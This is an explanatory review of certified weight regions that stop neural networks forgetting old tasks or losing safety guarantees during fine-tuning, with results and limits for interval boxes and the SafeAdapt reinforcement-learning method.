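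During later training, an update may take some weights outside the box. The method then moves each of those weights back to the nearest limit. With the square box above, if an update gave w = 1.5 and v = 0.9, the method would move w to 1.62 and leave v unchanged. This correction would be unnecessary, because the original update gives a safe output of 1.35. A certified region guarantees that all the weights inside it are acceptable, but some weights outside it may be acceptable too.

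If the developer projects the weights into the box after every step, the guarantee also covers the time between checkpoints, so the certified requirement could not, for example, fail at step 3 and hold again at step 10. For a series of tasks, the developer computes a box for each task and keeps the weights inside all of the boxes at once. The overlap shrinks with every task and can become empty. Training then has to stop unless the developer has kept some of the old data to compute new boxes.

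### From a sample of inputs to all of them

The requirement concerns the average over all inputs the task might produce, but the calculation uses a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with a standard inequality due to Hoeffding. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a permitted chance β of being wrong, the worst-case score on the sample has to be below δ by at least

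√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 examples and β = 1%, the correction is 0.015, so a developer who wants to guarantee 90% accuracy needs a guaranteed minimum of 91.5% on the sample. With 1,000 examples, the required minimum is 94.8%. Chebyshev's inequality, which the paper also gives, needs only a finite variance but can require a correction of 0.05 even with 10,000 examples.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box. The paper's text calls for held-out examples, but its pseudocode uses the same dataset for the training and the search, so anyone following the pseudocode should keep fresh examples for the final check. Testing ten boxes and keeping the best also weakens the guarantee. To keep the overall probability of failure at 1%, β has to be 0.1% for each box, which raises the correction to 0.019.

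The resulting guarantee covers the worst case over weights but only the average over inputs. An input with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing has only about a 1% chance of being in a sample of 10,000, and even if it were included, it would barely affect the average. Fine-tuning could therefore reverse the model's answer to that input while the weights stay within the certified region.

### Results by task and model size

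Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task. They compared it mainly with methods that discourage forgetting without guarantees, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Task | Weights the region covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, learned two at a time | All of a small network with two convolutional layers | Accuracy competitive with other methods, plus a guaranteed minimum |
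| CIFAR-10 images, learned two categories at a time | Only the classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18 | Competitive accuracy, but in one setting the guaranteed minimum was below what other methods achieved |
| Hate speech, moving to five new datasets | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | A useful guaranteed minimum on the old data, sometimes at a cost on the new |
| Sentiment in eight languages | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Accuracy comparable to EWC, with a useful guaranteed minimum |

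The guarantees cover less as the models get larger. In the last two rows, training updates only a classifier with a few thousand weights. The language model stays fixed and only turns text into a list of numbers. These results support the claim that guarantees can be practical in systems that include a language model, but they do not show that anyone can certify an update to the language model itself.

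The regions can also be too restrictive for the network to learn much. In one test on digits, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Giving the search a few examples of that task in advance, so that the region could include the weights the task would need, raised accuracy to 73%, with large differences between runs. The best result without advance examples was 39%. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

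Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds loosen with depth and width. Uncertainty in the early layers has the most room to grow, so in a deep network those layers may become practically frozen. They argue that the method still works in principle for a network of any size, and that careful design and advance examples can put the available freedom where it is most useful. This can be hard, as shown by an earlier method, InterContiNet, which shrinks a large box until the requirement holds and whose published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰.

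### A certified region for an agent

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a fixed sample of inputs is unreliable because a changed agent reaches different situations. Instead of sampling, it uses a function supplied by the developer to mark every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. It requires the agent's preferred action to be safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. This is a worst-case guarantee over inputs as well as weights.

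The preferred action can change abruptly, so the search again needs a smooth substitute. SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions. If M actions are safe in a state and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), the most likely of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the preferred action is safe. If three of four actions are safe, for example, a total above 75% is enough.

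The threshold is necessary because the total probability of the safe actions can rise even as an unsafe action becomes the most probable. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe action. At first the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, which total 0.60, and the first safe action is the most probable. If these probabilities change to 0.38 and 0.23, the total rises to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most probable at 0.39. This cannot happen when the total stays above the threshold, which is two thirds in this case.

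The tests of SafeAdapt used two grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. Each agent first learned one layout and received extra training until it was safe in every state of that layout. It then adapted to a second layout. SafeAdapt trained the agent on the second layout with PPO and moved the weights back into the certified box after every update. The comparison methods were unrestricted PPO and PPO with EWC.

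| Measure | Unrestricted | EWC | SafeAdapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake 4×4: risky states with a safe choice, old layout | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake 4×4: safe episodes, old layout | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake 4×4: reward, new layout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8×8: risky states with a safe choice, old layout | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake 8×8: reward, new layout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
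| Poisoned Apple 5×5: risky states with a safe choice, old layout | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5: safe episodes, old layout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5: reward, new layout | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the old layout in every run, as the theorem requires. On the small grids, this did not reduce performance on the new layout. On the 8×8 grid, the agent probably failed to reach the goal in one run out of eight. The paper reports an average reward of 0.88 over ten runs, but the reward in each run is 0 or 1, so that average is impossible with ten runs and fits seven successes in eight. In Poisoned Apple, the other agents were unsafe only in states they never reached in normal play, so a developer who watched complete games would have seen no difference.

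A safety certificate also doesn't preserve skill. With SafeAdapt, the Poisoned Apple agent's reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with unrestricted training. The certificate covers only the old layout, so the agent can still fall through the ice or eat poisoned apples in the new one while learning it.

The theorem assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action. When three out of four moves are safe, the certificate guarantees only that the safe moves have more than 75% of the probability, so an agent that samples its actions could still choose an unsafe one almost a quarter of the time. The marks on unsafe actions also cover only the next step, so the method would not rule out a move that is harmless in itself but leaves no safe way out. Anisimov and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action, and suggest deriving the marks from existing tools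 that plan several steps ahead.

The larger obstacle is the number of states. The Frozen Lake network has roughly 5,600 weights and a 4×4 grid has 16 squares, so a program can check every square. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs of 100 tokens, and nobody has a function that marks every harmful continuation. Anisimov and colleagues say that small, discrete environments let them test the guarantee from end to end, and they leave continuous and infinite state spaces to future work. For larger networks, they point to methods that give tighter bounds but take more computation. Where a guarantee that holds with certainty would be too restrictive or too hard to compute, they propose a probabilistic one.
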